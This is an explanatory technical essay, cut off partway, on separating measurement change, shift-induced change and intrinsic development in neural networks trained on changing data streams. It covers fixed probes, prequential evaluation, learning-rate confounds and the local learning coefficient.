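# Telling data-driven change from intrinsic development when a model trains on a changing stream

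## What can change when a model trains on a stream

Neural networks often seem to develop in stages as they train. A network improves at one thing for a while, then reorganises internally and begins to improve at another. Researchers who study this development mostly draw the training data from one unchanging source, but many large models train on data that changes along the way, sometimes by design and sometimes because the world behind the data has changed. When a stage appears in such a run, the new data may have caused it, or it may be one that would have occurred anyway. It is also possible that the network barely changed and the stage appears only because the test data is different.

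Training works by repeated small corrections. A network computes its output with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is higher the worse the network predicts those examples) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(w_t; B_t), \qquad B_t \sim q_t .$$

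Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch, drawn from the distribution $q_t$, $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Practical optimisers smooth and rescale the gradient, but they still compute it from the batches. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A loss one nat lower means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 times as much probability, on a geometric average.

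The stream is the sequence of batches, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. The stream is stationary if $q_t$ never changes. Language models increasingly train on non-stationary streams. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes their training as a sequence of phases that starts with a broad corpus, moves to a smaller and more specialised mixture, and ends with a narrow target set.

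### Stages on unchanged data

When a model trains on a stationary stream, changes in the data cannot explain its development. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked a very small language model over 50,000 training steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and had two layers and 3.4 million weights. It trained on each text once, at a constant learning rate. The researchers placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the model's complexity, and then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

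| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss (nats) | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | Which token tends to follow which (bigram statistics) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | To use a token's position; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | Previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | Induction heads, the second half |
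| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | No significant change found |

The induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence in the same text. It consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this. The first head marks each position with the token just before it. The second attends to a position where that mark matches the current token, and raises the predicted probability that the token there will come next. After a model acquires the circuit, it predicts the end of a repeated "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* much better. It becomes worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier instances of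 "Mrs".

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the circuit formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The researchers checked in two ways whether something outside the model had caused the change. No scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay appeared to fall in the window, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change.

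When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their run with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the batches, the first four stages appeared every time, but LM5 split further in three of the five runs. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints and on how strongly one smooths the curve. Although the induction circuit is important, LM3 and LM4, the stages in which it forms, together contribute only about 13 per cent of the total fall in loss. The heads that later form the circuit had already begun to work together during LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. On a changing stream, the data that started a change may therefore have arrived well before the change became visible.

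A model can also switch from one way of solving a problem to another while its data stays the same. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 16 pairs $(x_k, y_k)$. Each $x_k$ is a random vector of eight numbers, and $y_k = \mathbf{t}^\top x_k$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The vector $\mathbf{t}$, called the "task", is the same throughout a sequence, and the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs. Each task comes from a fixed list of $M$ vectors.

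Two strategies do well here. Ridge regression fits the task to the pairs so far,

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ collect the earlier inputs and outputs. It works for tasks on or off the list. The other strategy memorises the list and averages its entries, giving entry $\mathbf{t}_m$ a weight proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{t}_m^\top x_j)^2\big)$, so that entries which fit the pairs badly drop out. For any finite list memorising gives the lower loss on the training distribution, by a margin that shrinks as the list grows. It does worse on tasks that are not on the list.

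With very short lists, the transformers went straight to memorising the tasks. With 362 tasks or more, they approached ridge regression and were still close to it when training stopped at 150,000 steps. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as they memorised the list. Their loss on new tasks fell and then began to rise at about step 2,570 for 16 tasks, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128. Nothing changed in the data during the 64-task run, but someone who watched only this loss would have seen the model start to lose a general skill and would probably have looked for a cause in the data.

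Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with a trade-off from Bayesian statistics, which after $n$ examples favors the solution with the lowest value of roughly $n\ell + \lambda\log n$, where $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ its complexity. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can be favored early and then replaced by a more complex one. For example, using invented figures, a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 20 put the crossover just below $n = 20{,}000$. But gradient training is not Bayesian inference, and the formula implies that ridge regression must always be replaced eventually, which did not happen with the longer lists. The learning rate was also still rising at every turn. However, it followed the same schedule in every run and was about 0.00015 at the turn with 16 tasks and 0.0009 at the turn with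 128, so the turns cannot have been triggered by the learning rate reaching one particular value.

### How a stream changes

Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, describe a changing stream using a hidden context $c_t$. At time $t$ the data comes from $P(x, y \mid c_t)$, and the stream drifts when $c_t$ changes.

Drift can be abrupt, as in one experiment in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), where a language model trains on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then switches to 200 billion tokens of German web text. In gradual drift, the old source stays active while the new one takes over. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of Kate, a news reader who increasingly prefers real-estate news as her interest in buying a flat grows. The first few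 items from a new source are easy to mistake for noise, so gradual drift has no clear date to compare with the start of a stage in the model's development. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as with the seasons in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026).

The effect of drift also depends on what changes. Lesort and colleagues separate a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, from a change in the relation of target to input, $P(y\mid x)$. For a language model, the input is the preceding text and the target is the next token. More recipes and fewer court rulings in the stream would change the inputs. The election of a new president changes the relation, because a different name now follows "the president is". A model that already predicts recipes well can take in more of them with little change to its weights, but it has to change its weights to predict the new name. Even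 a slight shift may disturb learning considerably. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) offers this as a possible explanation for why further training on the Pile gave different results from a move to SlimPajama, a similar and partly overlapping collection.

### Three sources of an apparent stage

A measured value may jump some time after the stream has drifted. The literature has no standard terms for the possible reasons, so the three definitions below are provisional.

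A *measurement change* is a change in a measured value that arises only because the data used for measuring changed, so it can occur even when the weights stay fixed. A *shift-induced change* is a change in the weights that would not have occurred, or would have occurred at a different time, if the data distribution had stayed the same. For example, if new data makes the induction circuit form 2,000 steps earlier, the shift caused the earlier timing even though the circuit would have formed anyway. *Intrinsic development* is a change in the weights that would also have occurred if training had continued on data from a stated, unchanged reference distribution.

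A little algebra shows how the three add up. Let $m(w, D)$ be the quantity of interest, measured on weights $w$ with data $D$. The stream drifts after step $s$, and someone compares step $s$ on the old data with a later step $t$ on the new. Write $w'_t$ for the weights that the model would have had at step $t$ if the old distribution had continued. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
m(w_t, D_{\text{new}}) - m(w_s, D_{\text{old}})
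&= \big[m(w_t, D_{\text{new}}) - m(w_t, D_{\text{old}})\big] && \text{(measurement)}\\
&\quad + \big[m(w_t, D_{\text{old}}) - m(w'_t, D_{\text{old}})\big] && \text{(shift-induced)}\\
&\quad + \big[m(w'_t, D_{\text{old}}) - m(w_s, D_{\text{old}})\big] && \text{(intrinsic)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

For example, a model's loss might rise from 3.0 at step $s$ to 3.6 at step $t$, so that the model looks worse by 0.6. If the later weights score 2.9 on the old data and the weights from an undisturbed run score 2.7, the measurement term is +0.7, the shift-induced term is +0.2 and the intrinsic term is −0.3. The model has improved on the old data, though less than it would have without the shift. It looks worse because the later test data is harder.

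The sum is exact, but measuring only on old data doesn't show how much the model has learned about the new text. If the weights at step $s$ would have scored 4.5 on the new text, the later score of 3.6 reflects substantial learning that none of the three terms shows separately. A probe distribution, a set of data fixed in advance for measuring every checkpoint, therefore needs to cover the new kind of data as well as the old.

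### Intrinsic relative to what

The quantity $w'_t$ in the formula is difficult to obtain because the actual run never produces it. Almost no part of a change is independent of data. Apart from weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, every correction is a gradient computed on some batch, so even the stages seen in training on the Pile came from its data. "Intrinsic" can therefore only sensibly mean that the change would also have happened on the reference distribution, which makes the question counterfactual. In practice, answering it requires an estimate of the undisturbed run or a counterfactual branch, a second run that starts from a saved checkpoint and continues on the old data.

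Whether a change counts as intrinsic or shift-induced therefore depends on the reference distribution. Suppose one of Carroll and colleagues' transformers trains on 512 tasks for 60,000 steps and only 64 after that, and then switches from ridge regression to memorising the 64 tasks. If the reference is the 512-task distribution, the change is shift-induced, since transformers trained on that many tasks kept using ridge regression until the end of training. If the reference is the 64-task distribution, the same change is intrinsic, because a transformer makes it there without any shift. The two verdicts are compatible because they are relative to different distributions, so a claim that a stage is intrinsic is incomplete without a reference distribution.

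The choice of reference data may make little difference for some stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models with three architectures and between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Some of the models had trained on the Pile and others on OpenWebText. In all of them, the predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences. A researcher who used either collection as the reference would presumably call this progression intrinsic. However, both collections are broad and contain a lot of English, and the test sentences were also in English, so the result is weak evidence about a reference made up of, say, program code.

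Choosing the reference does not fully determine what would have happened, because two runs on the same distribution still differ in their batches and initial weights. These differences can affect development, as the late stages of Hoogland and colleagues' five seeds show. A difference between the actual run and an undisturbed one is evidence of data-driven change only if it is larger than the difference between two undisturbed runs.

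### Interaction and the learning rate

Some changes cannot be divided between data and model because they are interactions, effects that need both particular data and a particular model state. Suppose text full of repeated names enters the stream at step 7,000, when previous-token heads exist, and induction heads form at once. The same text has no such effect at step 500, because there is nothing yet for induction heads to build on, and with ordinary text at step 7,000 they form much later. The change can't be split into a share due to the text and a share due to the model's state, but researchers can combine different data with different model states and see which combinations produce the effect. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports one such comparison with a negative result, in which models that started from an earlier checkpoint of training on the Pile did not learn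 SlimPajama any faster.

The learning rate causes a more ordinary kind of trouble, since developers often change it at the same moment as the data. Many recent models go through a phase in which the learning rate falls while higher-quality data comes in, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), and the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that developers commonly extend the length of text the model can handle in this phase too. A falling learning rate lowers the loss by itself. The formula that *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses for training without any shift is

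$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2 ,$$

where $S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates so far, $S_2$ grows as the learning rate comes down, and the remaining letters are positive constants to fit. A larger $S_2$ means a lower loss, with no new data involved.

*MiniLingua* (2025) documents a small model for European languages whose loss dropped sharply over the last tenth of training. In that phase the learning rate fell linearly to zero, and the developers moved to a mixture with 30 per cent high-quality data. They attribute the drop to the high-quality data, which naturally gives a lower loss. That is plausible, but the run cannot confirm it because several effects may be combined. Easier text would lower the training loss even with frozen weights, better text may have taught the model something, and the falling learning rate would have lowered the loss on the old mixture too. Under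 the definitions above, the learning rate's contribution counts as intrinsic if the reference run follows the same schedule, but it reflects a setting the developers chose and is weak evidence of how far the model had matured.

Researchers can control for the learning-rate schedule by comparing runs that share it. *KletterMix* (2026) compares five runs started from one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. All five used the same optimiser settings and the same falling learning rate, and differed only in how much of their training data came from KletterMix, a German dataset. The schedule alone therefore cannot explain a systematic difference between the runs, although the effect of the German text might have been larger or smaller at a constant learning rate.

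## Measure every checkpoint on the same data

Measurement change is the easiest of the three sources to remove. If every checkpoint of a run is scored on the same texts, any difference in score must come from the weights. Choosing the texts and the score is harder, because a badly built probe can hide a real change or show one that never happened.

### Two checkpoints and two sets of data

Write

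$$L(w,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\ell(w;x)\big]$$

for the average loss of weights $w$ on data from the distribution $q$. Suppose that $w_1$ comes from before a drift and $w_2$ from after it. A researcher evaluates both on held-out text (text that the model never trains on) from the old distribution $q_1$ and from the new one, $q_2$. With invented figures, in nats per token, the results might be:

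| | Old data $q_1$ | New data $q_2$ | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights $w_1$ | 2.50 | 2.30 | −0.20 |
| New weights $w_2$ | 2.45 | 2.20 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the weights | −0.05 | −0.10 | |

The training log of such a run would contain only the 2.50 for the old weights on the old text and the 2.20 for the new weights on the new text. The model seems to have improved by 0.30. But the old weights already score 2.30 on the new text, so most of the fall comes from the new text being easier to predict.

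How much of the fall belongs to the weights depends on the order of subtraction. If one changes the weights first and the data second, the weights account for −0.05 and the data for −0.25, which is the order that the three-term formula in the previous section follows. In the opposite order the weights account for −0.10 and the data for −0.20. Neither order has a better claim than the other, because the two effects do not simply add up:

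$$
\begin{aligned}
L(w_2,q_2)-L(w_1,q_1) &= \underbrace{L(w_2,q_1)-L(w_1,q_1)}_{-0.05} + \underbrace{L(w_1,q_2)-L(w_1,q_1)}_{-0.20} + \underbrace{I}_{-0.05},\\
I &= L(w_2,q_2)-L(w_1,q_2)-L(w_2,q_1)+L(w_1,q_1).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last term is the interaction, the extra improvement that appears only when the new weights are evaluated on the new text. It concerns the evaluation data, so it does not show which training data caused the improvement.

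One compromise splits the interaction equally, which attributes −0.075 to the weights and −0.225 to the data. Because $L$ is an average over texts, −0.075 is also the change in loss on a probe that is half old text and half new. On a probe with 30 per cent new text, the loss would fall by 0.065. It is safer to report all four losses, because the average can hide opposite changes. If the new weights were 0.10 worse on the old text and 0.10 better on the new, the average change on the half-and-half probe would be zero, even though the model had both forgotten something and learned something.

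*TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models that keep training as new months of data arrive, scores every checkpoint on every evaluation month. Some months are harder than others, so the benchmark adjusts each score by subtracting what a single reference model, Oracle-2024-07, scored on the same month. Subtracting the score of the checkpoint that had just trained on that month would be riskier, because if that checkpoint scored poorly, all the others would look good.

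The correction does not affect a comparison of two checkpoints on the same month, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores. It matters when each checkpoint is scored on its own month, but it solves only part of the problem. Suppose the reference model scored 2.10 on $q_1$ and 1.95 on $q_2$ in the example above. The model's distance from the reference would then shrink from 0.40 to 0.25, an apparent gain of 0.15. That still exceeds the 0.05 or 0.10 that the weights contributed, because the old weights were already closer to the reference on the new text. To isolate the weights' contribution, one has to score both checkpoints on the same month.

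### Choosing the data

*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) uses two probes to test classifiers on both old and new data. "Factory accuracy" uses held-out samples of the kind the model saw in pre-training, and "Stream accuracy" uses held-out samples of the later stream. A simple way to build both probes is to withhold a fixed fraction of each period's data, say one document in a thousand, by a rule set before training starts. Since the earlier checkpoints still exist, the researcher can score them on the later probes too, which fills the top right-hand cell of the table.

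The dates that divide old data from new need some care because they can affect how much forgetting is measured. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech university's internet provider. They split the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, keeping the stream, model and training budget the same. Forecasting error and measured forgetting still differed substantially between splits. The splits also determined the order of training, so part of the difference may reflect real differences in what the models learned.

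Filat and colleagues also propose a check that requires no training, which is to move each boundary slightly and compute how much the distances between the resulting tasks change. Shorter windows were more sensitive. In the two-checkpoint example, an old probe that accidentally contained 10 per cent new text would change the measured effect of the weights from −0.05 to −0.055, a harmless error. But a short window next to an abrupt shift could consist mostly of the wrong kind of text.

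The design also depends on the type of drift. When the right answer has changed, such as the name of the president, a model that has learned the new answer scores worse on an old probe. Such items belong in a separate probe, where a rising loss can count as evidence of learning. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes "zoom-in" drift, in which the new data concentrates on a region that the old data covered only thinly. A random sample of the old stream would contain few examples from that region, so the researcher has to oversample it.

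Synthetic text can isolate one skill. If a string of random tokens occurs twice, only the first occurrence helps to predict the second, so the loss on the second measures induction and little else. Carroll and colleagues' tasks from outside the training list similarly isolated ridge regression. But a model may handle synthetic text well and rarely use the skill on ordinary sentences, or the reverse.

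A well-designed score can partly isolate a skill on natural text too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, discusses a score from Olsson and colleagues, the difference between the losses at the 500th and 50th tokens. The model's general competence affects both losses, so the difference mainly reflects the benefit of the longer context. The texts must still be the same at every checkpoint, because more repetitive texts would improve the score even if the model's weights had not changed. The data-refined LLC involves the same choice of data. It measures how tightly the average loss on a probe constrains the weights, rather than the loss itself.

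### Sample size, tokens and context

A probe's average loss depends on which texts happen to be in it. For $n$ independent texts whose losses have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Here $n$ should count texts, not tokens, because tokens within a text are not independent. A thousand articles of a thousand tokens each contain a million tokens, but the standard error is closer to that of a thousand independent observations.

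Using the same texts for both checkpoints makes the comparison much more precise. A text that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. If the two sets of losses have the same standard deviation and correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}} .$$

Suppose $s = 0.6$ nats and $n = 1{,}000$. With a fresh sample for each checkpoint, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error is about 0.027, so an improvement of 0.05 is less than two standard errors. With the same texts and a correlation of 0.99, the standard error falls to 0.0027. Matching that precision with fresh samples would take a hundred times as many texts. The interaction is harder to measure because it combines four averages. With four fresh samples, its standard error would be 0.038, so the −0.05 in the table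 could easily be chance. With one fixed set of old texts and one of new, the standard error would be about 0.004.

These error bars cover only the choice of texts. They do not include the variation between training runs, which requires several seeds.

Noise also biases a common measure of forgetting upward. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) both compute forgetting as a model's best accuracy on a task at any stage minus its final accuracy. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error of one percentage point, the best would exceed the last by about 1.5 points on average, and the model would appear to have forgotten something. Testing every checkpoint on the same texts reduces the bias because the checkpoints then largely share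 the same errors. Researchers can also choose the comparison checkpoint in advance.

The way the probe is fed to the model has to stay fixed too. Loss per token depends on how the tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-character passage is 600 nats. The loss is 2.4 nats per token if the tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens, but 3.0 if a different tokeniser splits it into 200 and the total loss stays the same. If the tokeniser has to change during a run, nats per character (0.6 in both cases) is a fairer unit, although the new tokeniser may also affect how well the model predicts.

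Longer passages also lower the average loss without any change in the weights, because language models predict better when they have more preceding text. If a model's loss is 2.7 on the first 500 tokens of a passage and 2.4 on everything after that, its average is 2.55 on passages of 1,000 tokens and 2.44 on passages of 4,000. If developers extend the context from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens when they change the data, an evaluation script that follows the new setting will report a drop in loss of 0.11 from the added length alone. Evaluations should use the old length throughout, with a separate probe at the new length to test whether the model has learned to use distant text.

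### Leaks and blind spots

Probe text can leak into the stream because web collections contain many copies of the same article, and a later crawl may pick up a document that the researcher withheld from an earlier one. The model then partly memorises the leaked text. If 2 per cent of the probe texts leak and their loss drops from 2.5 to 0.5, the average loss falls by 0.04, almost as much as the whole improvement on old data in the example. The drop would also coincide with the arrival of new data, which is when a researcher would be looking for a stage.

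Searching the stream for long passages from the probe finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Checking the loss on each text can also reveal a leak, which produces a large fall on a few texts, whereas a general improvement usually produces a small fall on many. Overlap is sometimes intentional. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tests models on their training examples after each of 100 successive tasks because it studies memorisation.

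A probe can also miss what the model learns. If a stream moves from English to German, the loss on an English probe may stay flat while the model learns German. A probe built from held-out data from every period will contain some of the new material, but its average loss may still hide a narrow skill. If a skill matters for one token in 500 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 4 nats, the average falls by only 0.008 nats.

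The remedy is to save the loss of every probe token at every checkpoint and look for patterns afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a study that did this for one million held-out tokens in five training runs. It recorded when each token was first learned and whether its loss later rose again, and some tokens showed sudden changes at similar points in all the runs. They also cover POLCA, which clusters examples whose losses follow similar paths during training. The clusters correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly without a visible change in the overall loss, and nobody had to name the concepts beforehand. These methods still cannot reveal a skill that none of the probe texts requires.

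### Jumps that the score creates

Some scores make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a test answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$, or $e^{-10\ell}$, where $\ell=-\ln p$ is the loss per token.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
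|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

As $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the loss falls by 0.47 nats and the test score gains 11 points. From 0.80 to 0.95, the loss falls by only 0.17 nats, but the score gains 49 points. Someone who saw only the test score would place a stage in the second interval and miss most of the earlier improvement.

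This kind of score also shifts when the stream's answers get longer or shorter. If newer test questions have answers of five tokens instead of ten, the score of a model with $p = 0.90$ rises from 35 to 59 per cent without any change in its weights.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in language models are artefacts of such scores. Barez and colleagues recount this argument and accept it for some reported cases. It doesn't explain other sharp changes, which researchers have observed in continuous measures, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations within one training run. If a jump disappears when one plots the loss on the same probe, the score probably created it. If the jump remains, the score doesn't explain it, but it is still unclear what happened inside the model.

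A model's overall performance can change sharply even when none of its parts does. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and the sharp transition came from the sum of their largely additive contributions. For example, suppose that the heads together raise the log-odds of the correct token from −5 to +5 at a constant rate. The token's probability then rises from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, with about three quarters of that rise in the middle 40 per cent of the period. The model would appear to acquire the skill within that window, even though each head had developed at a steady pace throughout. A researcher could search correctly for a single component that had suddenly switched on and still not find one.

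The choice of score also affects the two-by-two decomposition. If training lowers the loss by 10% on both data sets, from 2.50 to 2.25 on one and from 2.00 to 1.80 on the other, the interaction is +0.05 in nats and zero in percentages. An interaction that appears in only one unit is weak evidence that the model learned something special about the new data.

### Scoring each batch before training on it

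When a training run uses each text only once, the training curve already measures loss on unseen data, because the program computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. Data-stream researchers call this test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation. It requires no extra computation, but every point on the curve comes from different data.

Research on online continual learning, where models learn from small batches that arrive one after another, shows how badly such a score can mislead. *Online Continual Learning With Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) introduced a large image benchmark for this setting. A model predicts the labels of each incoming batch before training on it, and the accuracy of these predictions is called online accuracy. A later test on historical data measures what the model has retained. *Rapid Adaptation in Online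 Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined online accuracy on two streams of photographs ordered by timestamp. CGLM contains pictures of 10,788 landmarks. CLOC, the stream from the 2021 benchmark, contains 39 million pictures, each of which a model must assign to one of more than 700 places.

Hammoud and colleagues began with a classifier that ignores the pictures and predicts the most frequent label among the last few examples. On CGLM, repeating the previous label was right half the time, against 0.01 per cent for random guessing. On CLOC, the classifier reached 17 per cent, against 2 per cent for random guessing. Neighbouring pictures often share a label, presumably because people upload several photographs of one place together, and a model can raise its online accuracy by exploiting this.

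They then built a neural network, OverAdapt, to do the same thing by training only its last layer, and only on the most recent examples. Its online accuracy was 82 per cent on CGLM and 27 per cent on CLOC, but the final model had kept almost nothing, scoring 5 and 1 per cent on held-out pictures from the whole stream. A network that trained all its layers on a random sample of everything it had seen scored lower online, at 34 and 14 per cent, but higher on the held-out pictures, at 42 and 18 per cent.

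The same effect could look like a developmental stage. If people began to upload their pictures in longer series, the online accuracy of a model like OverAdapt would rise even if it recognised landmarks no better than before. A blind classifier run alongside the model would reveal this, because its accuracy would rise at the same time. Language-model developers usually shuffle their data, which weakens the correlation between neighbouring batches, but a stream ordered by date or source may retain it.

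Hammoud and colleagues proposed testing on slightly later examples instead. Their measure, "near-future accuracy", skips ahead by the smallest distance at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 examples on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. This reversed the ranking, with networks trained on a random sample of the past outperforming those trained on the latest examples. A survey of continual learning for language models, *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), lists the measure. Near-future accuracy corrects for the similarity of neighbouring examples but still uses new test data at every step, so it does not remove measurement change.

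Next-batch error is useful for measuring how well a system serves its current users. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) make the average error on the next observation the goal of learning, since a system that has to act in a changing world may do better to forget what no longer applies. They note that this error equals the ordinary test error when the data distribution stays the same. When the distribution changes, next-batch error can fall even if the weights have hardly changed.

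Recent work tends to report both kinds of score. Cossu and colleagues recommend using test-then-train scores to measure performance on current data and held-out sets from earlier periods to measure retention. The two scores can favour different methods. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), the method DER++ scored lower than the system it was compared with on incoming batches (97.0 per cent against 97.7), but 1.7 points higher on a test, run every 50 batches, of all the classes that had appeared by then.

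Even that test is not a fixed probe, because the set of classes grows. If a model scores 90 per cent on each of two tasks and zero on a newly added third, its average drops to 60 even though its weights haven't changed. The paper's "stability gap" avoids this by measuring only the tasks already learned. It is the accuracy on those tasks just before a switch minus the lowest accuracy on them within the next thousand batches. A model may recover from this drop before the next saved checkpoint, so widely spaced checkpoints can miss it even with a perfect probe.

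### Why a fixed probe cannot identify the cause

On a fixed probe, the measurement term in the three-term formula is zero, so the probe gives only the sum of the shift-induced change and the intrinsic development. In the worked example, the weights improved by 0.05 on the old data. If the model would have improved by the same 0.05 had the old distribution continued, the whole net change is intrinsic. If it would not have improved at all, the change is entirely shift-induced. If it would have improved by 0.15, the new data reduced the improvement by 0.10. All three cases are consistent with the same four losses, and neither a larger probe nor a better score could distinguish between them, because they differ only in weights that the actual run never produced.

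## Measure the model's complexity with the local learning coefficient

Two checkpoints can have the same loss on the same probe but solve the task differently. For example, a network that has memorised its training examples and one that has learned the rule behind them may both predict those examples almost perfectly. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a checkpoint. It can sometimes reveal a switch from one solution to the other, even if nobody knows in advance which skill to test. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

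### How quickly the low-loss region shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by a volume. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the average loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume approaches

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

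where $c$ is a constant, $m$ is a positive whole number and $\lambda$ is the LLC. In the simplest cases $m=1$ and the logarithm drops out. Either way,

$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\,\log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon)}{V(\epsilon/2)} .$$

The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

If a model has one weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$, the loss stays within a tolerance of 0.01 for every weight between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of length 0.2. Halving the tolerance shortens the interval to 0.141, which is $2^{-1/2}$ times as long, so the LLC is 1/2. The loss $w^4$ is flatter near its minimum, so the same tolerance gives a wider interval, of length 0.632. Halving the tolerance shortens this interval only to 0.532, which is $2^{-1/4}$ times as long, so the LLC is 1/4.

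A steep parabola has the same LLC as a shallow one. With the loss $100w^2$, the interval is a tenth as long as with $w^2$ at every tolerance, but it still shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time the tolerance is halved. In a model with several weights, each independent direction in which the loss is quadratic adds 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and directions that don't affect the loss add nothing. A model with $d$ weights therefore has an LLC of $d/2$ if the loss is quadratic in every direction, but a neural network's LLC is usually much lower than that.

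### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the checkpoint and see how much worse they are on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and the expectation is over weights drawn from $p$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ appears only in the product $n\beta$, which controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The localisation strength $\gamma$ controls how close the samples stay to the checkpoint.

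We can estimate the exponent from an average loss, as two examples show. With $\gamma = 0$ and the loss $w^2$, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/4.

The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

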